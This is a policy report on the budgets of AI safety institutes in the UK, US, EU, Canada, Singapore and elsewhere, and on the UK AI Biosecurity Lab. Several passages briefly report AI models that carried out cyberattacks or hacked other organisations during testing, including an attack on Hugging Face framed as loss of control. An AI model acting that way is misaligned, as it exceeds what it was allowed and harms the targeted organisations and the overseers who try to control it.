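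It is easy to omit the word "additional" when reporting this funding, just as it is easy to omit "up to" when reporting American budgets. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), a report for the newspaper City AM, lists "£120m for the AI Security Institute" within a package of more than £700 million. A reader who saw only that might take £120 million for AISI's whole budget.

The package also funded new bodies working in areas close to AISI's. It gave £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. It also provided £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and £60 million for AI-based cyber defences. AISI had studied loss of control since 2023, but the government assigned incident response to a separately funded unit.

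A later official total is harder to use. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026) put the Budget's new money for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and public services at £500 million, "on top of £200m at the last Spending Review". The matching items in Koopman's report, including the new security unit, total £314 million, or £479 million with the £165 million for biosecurity. The £200 million is less than AISI alone received in the 2025 review, so the Prime Minister's Office must have counted differently, perhaps by leaving out money that continued existing work.

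### The case for spending more

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the increase to growing concern after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. The Treasury did not cite the incidents when it announced AISI's money. It argued that the country would gain from AI only if infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. The government had also presented safety as a condition for growth in 2023 and 2025.

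Twelve days earlier, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) had made a broader case in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, comparing the present with 1833, when Britain appointed four factory inspectors for thousands of mills. Earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Narayan concluded that governments need institutions with deep expertise as well as laws.

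The history supports spending on expertise, but AISI is in almost the opposite position to the early factory laws, because it has specialists but cannot compel developers to do anything. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Seven weeks later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluations.

Burnham also made loss of control central to the official case again. On 30 November he warned that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human direction, and said that humans must always keep control. He drew on conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies, and asked AISI to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks.

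AISI must show a continued need for public money, so it has an interest in ministers taking seriously the risks it studies. That is a reason to publish its evidence so that others can check it, and publishing the letter helped. This interest does not show that AISI exaggerated the risks. The companies' security incidents were independent grounds for concern, and the Treasury had announced the £120 million five weeks before the letter appeared.

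AISI's workload is growing along with its budget. Burnham wants an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. The Treasury had listed technical standards among the purposes of the £120 million. Burnham has since also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, but has not announced any money for that work.

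AISI's budget may not stay flat at £60 million until 2030. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) refers to a further spending review, in which ministers could build the extra money into AISI's yearly budget or let it run out.

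## The US centre's $10 million a year

The British institute could plan on about £60 million a year until 2030, even before ministers promised it more, whereas the American institute's funding depends on Congress each year. For three fiscal years in a row, Congress has let NIST, the institute's parent agency, spend up to $10 million a year on it, but has not yet settled funding for the fourth.

| Fiscal year | Limit for the institute | Basis |
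|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | First appropriation, with no new money for NIST |
| 2025 | $10 million | Stopgap law that extended the 2024 terms for the whole year |
| 2026 | $10 million | Part of at least $55 million for AI work at NIST |
| 2027 | Undecided | Stopgap law until 11 December 2026 |

### No new money in 2024

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, a month into fiscal 2024. Congress did not pass the act funding NIST for that year until March 2024. The act allowed up to $10 million for the institute, but NIST had to find it within a research budget that Congress was cutting from $890.5 million to $857.2 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), a set of slides from the agency, calls this a "reprogramming" of existing funds.

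If NIST gave the institute the full $10 million, the agency's other research programmes shared $847.2 million, 4.9% less than the year before. Most of that loss came from the general cut, and the rest was money moved to the institute.

House members Haley Stevens, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had asked for a further $10 million for the institute. Congress did not grant it, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* (2024).

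### The increase that never became law

President Biden's budget request for fiscal 2025 included $65 million for AI work at the Commerce Department, of which $47.7 million was an increase for NIST, according to the law firm Akin's *President Biden Unveils Key AI Priorities in FY 2025 Budget Request*. The increase was nearly five times the institute's limit, but not all of it was for the institute. Szakal listed AI research, testing infrastructure, technical guidance and standards among the increase's purposes, and gave no separate figure for the institute.

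The Computing Research Association (2024) reported that Senate appropriators praised the institute's creation and that their bill offered "up to the requested levels" for NIST's AI work and the institute. The trade publication MeriTalk described the same bill as fully funding the request, so its account, too, omitted the "up to".

The Senate bill never became law. Congress instead funded the government for all of fiscal 2025 with a continuing resolution. According to a coalition letter posted by the advocacy group Public Knowledge (2025), NIST could still use up to $10 million a year for the institute, and the 2024 cut to NIST's overall budget stayed in place. The coalition asked the House for the $47.7 million again.

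The increase failed because Congress did not agree on a new spending act, not because it voted against the institute on its merits. The lack of a new act does more harm to a small body that needs to grow than to one that only needs to continue. Congress had set the $10 million as a seed budget, but it was becoming the recurring budget without any decision that it should.

### A loan from a technology fund

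The institute got an extra $10 million in July 2024 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the federal government. The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses the fund, announced the money. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) gave the reason that federal agencies had no standard process for evaluating AI systems before using them. A central testing resource was supposed to save the government billions of dollars, though GSA did not publish a calculation.

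This doubled the money available to the institute in its first year, at least on paper. Stevens welcomed it but pointed out that it was a one-time payment, and that investing in AI safety "requires consistent and sufficient appropriations". An institute can spend one-time money on equipment or a contractor's time, but it will hesitate to hire permanent staff with it.

Stevens called the money a grant, but the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls it a loan. The fund's project page, *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*, lists a repayment status of 20%, which suggests NIST has to pay back at least part of it. The page also shows that NIST had received the full $10 million and had committed $6.2 million of it.

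Some people put the centre's 2026 budget at $15 million rather than $10 million because they count part of the loan. The Institute for Progress split the loan evenly between fiscal 2025 and 2026, and added the $5 million for 2026 to that year's appropriation. This is a reasonable estimate of what the centre could spend in 2026, but the appropriation is a maximum, so $15 million is an upper limit. Any repayment will also come out of a later budget, unless Congress provides money for it.

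The loan also had a narrower purpose than the centre's present work. It was meant to help federal agencies use AI safely. The Institute for Progress counted it anyway, because building tests and running them on models serves both purposes.

### A new name and a different argument

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

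The tasks listed in the same statement changed less than his language did. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for national security risks. It would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which the British institute had also put near the top of its list. It would help write guidelines and voluntary standards, and would stay inside NIST.

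CAISI's new duties were to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries, including whether they contained hidden backdoors, and to follow international competition in AI. It was also to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. Its duties no longer included broader social harms, though the Biden administration had asked for the fiscal 2025 money partly to protect the public from AI's "societal risks", as FedScoop reported.

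The reasons for funding the body changed with its name. In 2024 NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, called the science of AI safety critical to the country's economic and national security. In its request for fiscal 2027, the Trump administration wanted to expand CAISI to speed up innovation, spread American AI around the world and secure "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Both administrations cited national security, but Biden's linked it to safety and Trump's to competition.

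Outside supporters adapted their case too. In April 2024 Public Knowledge promoted a joint letter calling for technical standards, test methods and objective evaluation techniques as the basis of AI governance. Two years later a coalition that included Public Knowledge used almost the same words in the letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, but the signatories now put America's lead in AI first and tied the money to the president's AI Action Plan. Their core argument, that somebody has to develop reliable tests and NIST is good at measurement, did not depend on which party was in power.

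The new mission did not affect the budget at first. Congress allowed up to $10 million for a centre for standards and innovation, the same limit it had set for a safety institute.

### What a ceiling means for the centre

The 2026 wording that Federal Budget IQ quoted gives NIST's AI programme at least $55 million, but CAISI only "up to" $10 million of that. Even if CAISI receives the full $10 million, at least $45 million goes to AI work elsewhere in NIST.

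In 2024, Congress described the first $10 million as money to establish the institute. By 2026 the purpose was to "expand on" NIST's AI efforts through the centre, but the amount had not changed. Prices had also risen, and at 3% annual inflation, $10 million in the third year buys what about $9.4 million bought in the first.

CAISI received $10 million in each of the three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). So NIST seems to have given the centre the full amount allowed, and "up to" has mattered more as a cap than as permission to give less.

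The Institute for Progress argues that NIST could find more money for CAISI on its own, because about 70% of its main research account is flexible and much of CAISI's work overlaps with that of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. This looks difficult, though. Federal Budget IQ reported that, under the 2026 act, agencies must follow the accompanying statement and get the appropriations committees' approval before cutting or redirecting money for any activity it names. NIST would therefore probably have to ask the committees before exceeding a limit they set.

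CAISI can get smaller amounts of support in other ways. Another agency can pay it to evaluate a model, or can lend it staff without charge. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-time expenses, worth tens of millions of dollars in a typical year. The Institute for Progress regards the payments and staff loans as stopgaps that would not support even a minimal version of the centre.

CAISI has still done a fair amount on this budget. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations and signed agreements with three more companies to test models before and after release, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). The number of evaluations is a poor guide to their depth, since a quick run of existing tests and a long investigation of a new model can each count as one.

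### The request for $27 million

In April 2026 the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million for fiscal 2027. The increase would pay for 34 new AI positions. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a July hearing, divides the increase into $11 million for evaluating American and foreign systems and $5 million for research on frontier models, publishing evaluations and "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

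NIST's own figures are slightly higher. Gates and Szakal (2026) wrote in *NIST Budget Update* that CAISI would grow from $11 million to $28 million. The committee's briefing splits the $17 million increase for AI into $16.053 million for CAISI's expansion and $0.947 million for adjustments to existing work. Adding both amounts to the 2026 limit of $10 million gives exactly $27 million. NIST's slides add the whole $17 million to $11 million, which seems to include the adjustment already, so they probably count the adjustment twice.

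As in 2024, CAISI's money would come from a shrinking agency. The administration favoured only AI in its request. It proposed cutting NIST's quantum research by $28 million and its biotechnology work by $19 million, and these cuts together are well over twice the increase for AI. It also proposed closing a $175 million programme that helps small manufacturers. Much of the fall in NIST's total budget comes from removing one-time local projects that Congress had added for 2026, but NIST would still lose 28% of its budget if those projects were excluded.

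The request soon looked dated because the administration had prepared it before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two models much better able to carry out cyberattacks on their own. The Institute for Progress describes a hasty government response, in which the White House set up a task force within days and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Weeks later, the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. The think tank concluded that $27 million would cover little more than a basic CAISI, and that the full job would take at least $84 million a year.

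### The bill for $20 million, and the amendment for $100 million

Obernolte's H.R. 9363, the main bill to strengthen CAISI, would write the centre into law and authorize $20 million a year for it. That is twice the 2026 limit but $7 million less than the president, who wanted to cut the rest of NIST, had requested two months earlier.

At the committee's meeting on 25 June 2026, Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. According to Roll Call, his reason was that nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. He expected a better idea of the amount by the time the bill reached the House floor. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the increase.

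In July Obernolte repeated that the right amount would be "closer to $100 million a year". His argument is plausible, since the bill gives CAISI a long list of duties, from testing foreign models to studying how far AI can do AI research by itself. But he has not published a costing, and a round figure ten times the current budget is easy to put off. The bill allows the commerce secretary to study whether the centre should move out of NIST and how much money it needs. It also requires a yearly report on the centre's budget, which would clear up confusion such as that between $27 million and $28 million.

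The text of the bill, in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), contains several other limits:

- CAISI could appoint no more than 15 technical experts outside the normal rules on federal pay, at up to the vice president's salary.
- It would still have no regulatory powers, and no government could use what a company tells it to regulate the company's activities.
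- The law would expire five years after enactment. If it passed in early 2027, CAISI would lose its legal basis early in 2032, partway through the last year for which the bill authorizes money.

The cap on experts could matter as much as the budget. Obernolte also offered an amendment to remove it, and withdrew that one too. Lofgren withdrew a third amendment, which would have authorized money for the "reimbursement of loans", according to the House Science Committee. She presumably meant the 2024 TMF loan, which would mean it was still a concern two years later.

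At the hearing on 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". He explained that the experts who can test frontier models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted the centre to attract talented people for "tours of duty", meaning a few years of government service. In 2023 Hogarth told the House of Lords much the same about the British taskforce.

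Kratsios's support matters because he speaks for the White House on science and technology. But he did not name a sum in the exchange that FedScoop reported, and the administration's formal position remained $27 million. That week, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Obernolte said the loss of control showed how urgent CAISI's mission was. The incident is a good reason for the government to have its own testers, but it does not show whether they need $27 million or $100 million.

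### A larger budget for a smaller role?

While Congress was discussing more money for CAISI, the White House appeared to be limiting what the centre could do with it. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that the White House was reining in the centre as concerns about national security grew. The day after the House committee's vote, Republican Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, in response to reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing the results of its tests on frontier models. His letter cited the Journal's article.

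A week before the article, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. Under it, the treasury secretary, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models, and decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". CAISI was not among the bodies Budd listed.

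The government had a serious reason for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how well a model can break into computer systems could help attackers. The NSA also has expertise in this that a standards agency lacks. Budd accepted both points but argued that CAISI's published work also helped American companies and researchers, for instance by showing security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the security agencies and publish where possible.

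In April the White House asked for $5 million for CAISI to do research and publish evaluations. By June it had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing them. If the reports were right, the White House had undercut part of its own budget request, and Congress could provide the money without the evaluations being published.

H.R. 9363 would give CAISI some protection. It would let the director publish evaluations, but companies' information only with their consent, and would guarantee the centre a place in White House discussions of AI policy. It would also let CAISI run classified tests by agreement with developers. Lutnick's 2025 statement put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations only, so the bill would extend its work into the area that the executive order gave to the NSA and its partners.

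### The 2027 bills and the law in December 2026

The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 spending bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May. The bill would give NIST's research programmes $725 million, which is $119 million less than in 2026 and $4 million less than the president wanted, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). Gates and Szakal's figures for the House bill do not include an amount for CAISI. If the House supported the full $27 million, NIST would have to make deeper cuts elsewhere than the president proposed.

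The Senate Appropriations Committee published its version six months later, on 12 November. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives $1.1 billion for NIST and lists AI among the fields it supports, again without a figure for CAISI. The House bill provides $1.03 billion for the agency without local projects and $1.3 billion with them. It is unclear from the Senate summary whether its total includes such projects, so the Senate and House figures may not be comparable.

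These totals don't specify CAISI's share. Congress has so far set the limit on CAISI's funding in the statements that accompany its spending acts, and only the final statement will determine the amount. In fiscal 2025 the Senate committee proposed as much for NIST's AI work as the president had requested, but the institute still ended the year with the same $10 million as before.

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October without a new appropriations act for NIST. The current continuing resolution expires on 11 December, and negotiators had not settled the funding levels by mid-November, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026). As of 5 December CAISI is therefore working at roughly its 2026 rate, or about $2 million from 1 October to 11 December. The $20 million in H.R. 9363 and the $27 million in the president's request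 are still proposals. If Congress passes another stopgap instead of a full-year act, CAISI will probably wait longer for most of its 34 new posts.

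## First budgets in the European Union, Canada, Singapore and elsewhere

Britain and the United States created new institutes, while other governments relied more on existing organisations. The European Commission built its AI Office inside an existing department. Canada opened a new office but left the research to two established organisations, and Singapore gave the role of safety institute to a research centre set up in 2022.

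The survey by Araujo and colleagues has a funding figure for most of the early bodies, but the figures date from October 2024 and several need correcting or explaining.

| Jurisdiction | Funding in the 2024 survey | Correction or later information |
|---|---|---|
| UK | £100 million until 2030 | £60 million a year planned to 2029-30, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| US | $10 million for 2024/2025 | Up to $10 million a year for 2024 to 2026; 2027 undecided |
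| EU | €46.5 million for set-up | Money moved from existing budgets; 38 more posts announced in July 2026 |
| Canada | C$50 million | Covers five years from 2024-25 |
| Singapore | $37 million for set-up in 2022 | A grant of S$50 million, made before the centre became an AI safety institute |
| Japan | Unclear | The institute sits within an existing government agency |
| France | Unclear | The government created a new national institute in January 2025 |

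Apart from the Canadian figure, the survey took its funding data from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a September 2024 brief by the think tank CFG. The brief therefore does not independently confirm those figures. This matters most for the EU, because the legal act that created the AI Office does not contain a funding total.

### How the Commission paid for the AI Office

The European Commission explained why it created the AI Office in its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). It wanted its own expertise on what advanced models can do and what risks they pose. It also had to prepare to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and wanted to support the use of AI across the Union. The decision took effect on 21 February 2024 so that preparations could start before the AI Act became law.

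The Office has three sources of money and staff:

- **Permanent officials** come from the Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, which assigns or moves its existing staff.
- **Contract staff** are a charge on the administrative budget of the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology.
- **Operating costs** come out of the part of the same programme that was already for AI.

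CFG puts the initial budget at €46.5 million and describes it as "reallocated from existing budgets", which fits these rules. The EU therefore started its office without new money, much as Congress had started the American institute.

Kroet (2024), in *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*, reported that Denmark, Finland and Sweden had asked how the Commission would redistribute the money and wanted assurances that the Office would have enough staff. The Commission replied that it was not counting on any additional financing within the EU's long-term budget for 2021 to 2027. Kroet described the Digital Europe Programme as money for cybersecurity and supercomputing projects, but the Office's operating costs were paid from the programme's AI budget, so those projects did not necessarily lose funding.

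CFG doesn't say what period the €46.5 million covers, so any yearly figure is uncertain. If the money had to last until the long-term budget ends in 2027, it would come to about €12 million a year.

It is also unclear how many posts the money paid for. The Commission told member states that the Office would need about 100 people, 80 of them new recruits and 20 transferred from other parts of the Commission. The Commission later estimated average pay for a mixed group of officials and contract staff at about €109,000 a year. At that rate, 100 people would cost about €11 million a year, and €46.5 million would cover them for a little over four years. The sum therefore roughly fits the planned team, but some of it had to cover operating costs, and the officials' pay came from elsewhere.

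The Office can also draw on support in kind. Under the 2024 decision, it must work with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, another part of the Commission, on testing general-purpose models. It must also cooperate with the EU's supercomputing body. The resources available for testing are therefore greater than the €46.5 million, but nobody has published by how much.

### From 85 staff to more than 140

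Eunews (2024) reported that the plan had grown to 140 people by the time the Office launched in May 2024. That December, the Office had only about 85 staff, about 30 of them working on the AI Act, according to Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024) called for more than 200 people to implement the rules.

Senior technical posts were especially slow to fill. CFG found that more than three months after its launch the Office had neither a head for its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist, whereas the British taskforce had recruited well-known researchers within a similar time. The delay was probably not due to a lack of money, since the Office had funding for these posts. CFG suggested that the Office might concentrate on regulation and leave safety research to a new institution.

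The Office reached its planned size in 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament in a written answer that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). After Anthropic revealed its Mythos model, a member had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules.

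Most of the staff therefore do work other than testing frontier models. The European Commission's page about the Office lists six units, including ones for robotics, AI in health and AI that benefits society. The British institute's £60 million a year pays for a much narrower set of jobs, so comparing the two bodies' total budgets is a poor way to judge how much each spends on evaluations.

### What enforcement adds to the cost

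The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the AI Act, gives the clearest figures for the cost of enforcement. The proposal would move some supervision from national authorities to the AI Office. The Office would supervise AI systems (products such as chatbots) whose developer also built the underlying model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

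The Commission estimated that these duties would need 53 full-time posts. It could fill 15 from its existing staff and would have to add 38. The cost would be €4.1 million in 2026, when most of the staff would work for only half the year, then €7.7 million in 2027 and €8.2 million after that.

| Item | Cost in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Pay for 48 contract staff and seconded national experts | €4.86 million |
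| Pay for 5 permanent officials | €0.94 million |
| Other administrative costs | €1.45 million |
| Operations | €0.50 million |
| **Total** | **€7.75 million** |

The total comes to about €146,000 per post. Almost all of it pays for staff and their overheads, because supervision is mostly casework. Staff would request companies' documents, training data and sometimes source code. They would handle complaints and serious incidents, oversee trials in real-world conditions, and impose penalties. They would also have to assess some products before companies could sell them. The Commission planned to move lawyers and procedural experts into this work and to extend its case-handling software.

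An institute that only tests needs few of these people. It can also keep within a fixed budget by testing fewer models, whereas a regulator's workload grows with the number of products the law covers and the number of complaints. A testing institute has other large costs, such as compute, and the €500,000 in the table would buy little of it. The Office has the advantage that since August 2026 companies have had to give it information and, where necessary, access to their models, which other institutes have to negotiate.

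The €7.7 million covers only the additional duties, not the full cost of enforcing the AI Act. The Office was already responsible for the rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission said its existing staff were fully occupied with implementing the Act. The extra cost to European taxpayers may be lower than the estimate, because national authorities would no longer have to do the same work.

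The Commission again planned to use existing money. The 2026 costs would come from the Digital Europe Programme's administrative budget, and most of the 2027 costs from its AI budget. Hiring more supervisors for the Office this way leaves the programme less to spend on AI projects.

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Four days later the Commission announced that 38 more people would join the Office to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). The Commission had asked for exactly 38 new posts eight months earlier, so the expansion was probably not a response to OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, shortly before the announcement, that their models had hacked other organisations during testing.

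### Whether the AI Office has enough people

Article 64 of the EU AI Act entitles the Office to "adequate resources" to enforce the Act, but does not specify a sum. The entitlement is "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so in practice the EU institutions that set the yearly budget decide what is adequate. The Office has a firmer legal basis than CAISI, but the law protects its existence and powers better than its funding.

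*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the team that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Virkkunen had counted 40 or more in the safety unit, perhaps because the two counts covered different groups. The 38 additional people will not necessarily double the evaluation team, since the Commission had requested them for product supervision.

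Eight think tanks and dozens of experts then called on the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech website for entrepreneurs. AI Founders expected the Commission, with only 36 officials, to act mainly on complaints rather than check companies systematically. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

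At €146,000 per post, the 124 extra people would cost about €18 million a year. Specialists who can test frontier models may well cost more, since AI companies also want them. The Commission invests more than €1 billion a year in AI research, development and innovation, according to data.europa.eu's *European AI Office*, so it could still afford the increase. Hiring may be harder, because the Office took about two years to grow to 140 people and would now be looking for more specialised staff.

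### Canada's C$50 million

On 7 April 2024 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced C$2.4 billion for AI in Canada, including C$50 million (about 2%) for a safety institute. DataGuidance's *Canada* converts these sums to about US$1.7 billion and US$37 million. *Federal government announces support for AI priorities* (Rutka, 2024) lists the rest of the package as C$2 billion for computing and C$350 million for AI adoption.

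Canada's budget of 16 April 2024 included C$50 million over five years from 2024-25 for the institute, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute establishment as part of Budget Bill 2024*. The act implementing the budget became law on 20 June, which secured the money, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Act to implement certain provisions of the budget (Bill C-69)*. Ministers gave the same figure when they launched the institute in Montréal on 12 November.

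The Canadian institute's funding averages C$10 million a year, or about US$7.4 million. That is somewhat less than the American institute's limit, but Canada set the funding for five years at once, so its institute could plan further ahead. The institute probably spent less than the average in its first year, because it opened with less than five months of the 2024-25 financial year left. Under the original plan, it is now in its third year and has funding until March 2029.

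The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) cited the use of AI in disinformation, cyberattacks and election interference, and argued that trust in AI would help "secure Canada's AI advantage". This is close to the British argument that safety supports growth. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing that prepared the minister for questions in Parliament, gave more weight to the dangers of frontier AI. It mentioned the development of bioweapons and the difficulty of keeping increasingly capable systems in line with human goals.

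The institute's own office, in the department of innovation and industry, handles policy and international relations. The research money goes to two other organisations:

- The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), an independent research organisation, funds projects that Canadian and foreign researchers propose.
- The National Research Council, a public research agency, runs projects on subjects the government chooses, such as cybersecurity, and joint work with institutes abroad.

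Neither the launch announcement nor the briefing shows how the C$10 million a year is split among CIFAR, the council and the office. The share for outside researchers is unknown, but it must be less than the full amount.

This arrangement suits a country with many AI researchers and a small budget, because the government does not have to persuade a large team to leave universities or companies. In CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024), Valérie Pisano, head of the Montréal research institute Mila, said many of its researchers were already working on the subject. But grants are a slow way to get a new model tested. A developer may offer access for only a few weeks before release and insist on secrecy, whereas academics need time to set up a project and usually want to publish the results. Canada would have to run such tests through the council or with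 a foreign institute.

The government called the C$50 million "initial" at the launch and in the briefing, which left room for an increase but did not promise one.

### Singapore's 2022 grant

Singapore's Digital Trust Centre dates from 1 June 2022 and received a set-up grant of S$50 million (about US$37 million) that year, according to CFG. The centre predates ChatGPT by six months, so the government cannot have based the grant on the cost of testing today's frontier models. The government made the centre its AI safety institute in May 2024. Canada's C$50 million was worth about the same in US dollars, but it was specifically for a safety institute.

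The official reason for the centre's new role was an agreement at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where Singapore and other governments agreed to create or designate institutes "to promote the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI". CFG lists the centre's work as testing, the safe design and use of models, and ways to show how and where AI has generated content.

Neither the survey nor the CFG brief gives the length of the grant. If it covered five years, it would be worth S$10 million a year, and about S$30 million would have been left when the centre took on its new role. This is only an illustration, as CFG could not establish how much remained, and Araujo and colleagues described the centre's current funding as unclear.

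The grant does not show what an AI safety institute costs, because part of it had probably paid for earlier research and the centre already had staff and a parent agency. Those advantages may explain why Singapore moved quickly. By September 2024 it had tested a frontier model by attacking its safeguards, while the EU, which had also adapted an existing organisation, was still looking for a head of AI safety.

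### Japan, South Korea, Australia and India

Japan, South Korea and Australia were among the first members of the institutes' international network, which met in November 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The 2024 survey gives no budget figure for any of the three.

Japan opened its institute in February 2024, and both CFG and Araujo and colleagues described its funding as unclear. This may be partly because the institute sits within the Information-technology Promotion Agency. If a host agency provides the staff and offices, it may not list their cost separately in its budget.

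CFG left South Korea and Australia out of its 2024 comparison because neither government had announced much detail about its plans. Both may have published budgets since then.

A government can also announce an institute long before it can test anything. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used public information up to August 2026 to assess how ready 24 countries were to manage the risks of frontier AI. Most did relatively well on having suitable institutions but worse on technical safety and evaluation.

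India's institute has no confirmed initial budget. The government's IndiaAI Mission set aside 20 crore rupees (200 million rupees, or roughly $2.4 million at 2024 exchange rates) for work on safe and trusted AI. According to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, the institute "may" use this money for its initial budget and could later receive funds from other parts of the mission. If it received the full amount, other safety projects under the mission might need other funding.

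## The UK AI Biosecurity Lab and contributions from AI companies

Government institutes have always needed some help from AI companies, mainly access to models. The AI Biosecurity Lab, which the British government announced in October 2026, will get £100 million in public money and up to £200 million in credits and other help from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The lab will use frontier AI to detect and respond to biological threats. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), it will start by working to detect new threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. The government reasoned that AI can speed up medical research but can also make it easier to do harm with biology. AISI tests models for that danger, whereas the lab will mainly use them as research tools.

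The £100 million is part of a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. The other £65 million is for monitoring biological threats and developing medical countermeasures, according to HM Treasury. The initiative also involves the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. These agencies may receive some of the £65 million, but the government did not say how it would divide the money. The initiative was the biggest item in an AI package of around £600 million, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The package also included the extra £120 million for AISI.

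### Who promised what

| Contributor | Contribution | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | Money | £100 million |
| OpenAI | Compute and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models | £100 million |
| Anthropic | Model credits, model access and technical support | Up to £100 million |
| Google DeepMind | Joint research, and possibly access to its Gemini and science models | None |
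| Basecamp Research, a London company that builds AI for biology | Access to its models, and expertise | None |

Official descriptions of the companies' share differ. The Treasury described all of the £200 million as "AI model credits", but the Cabinet Office included compute in OpenAI's part. It also listed Anthropic's credits, access and technical support together after a single figure of £100 million. If Anthropic engineers' time counts towards that figure, the lab will get fewer credits than the Treasury's description suggests.

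The Cabinet Office introduced the lab as backed by "up to £300mn of government funding and company commitments", three times the lab's actual budget. Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' share is not cash. The lab cannot use it to pay salaries or rent, or to run experiments on real pathogens.

### What a model credit is worth

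A model credit is a prepaid allowance for using a company's AI models. Developers usually charge business customers by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. When a customer with credit uses a model, the company deducts the price from that credit instead of sending a bill.

The face value of a credit is therefore what the company would charge for the usage, and providing it may cost the company much less. Suppose a company charges £10 per million tokens and spends £4 on the computers and electricity to process them. A £100 million credit then covers 10 trillion tokens, which cost the company £40 million. If the customer uses only half of the credit before it expires, the cost falls to £20 million. It could be lower still if the company has idle computers. But if its computers are fully occupied, the company has to turn away paying customers to serve the lab, and the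 real cost may be close to £100 million.

These numbers are invented, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said what its contribution will cost. The government also did not say whether the companies will deduct usage at list prices, at which the same face value buys less usage, or at the discounts that large customers can often negotiate.

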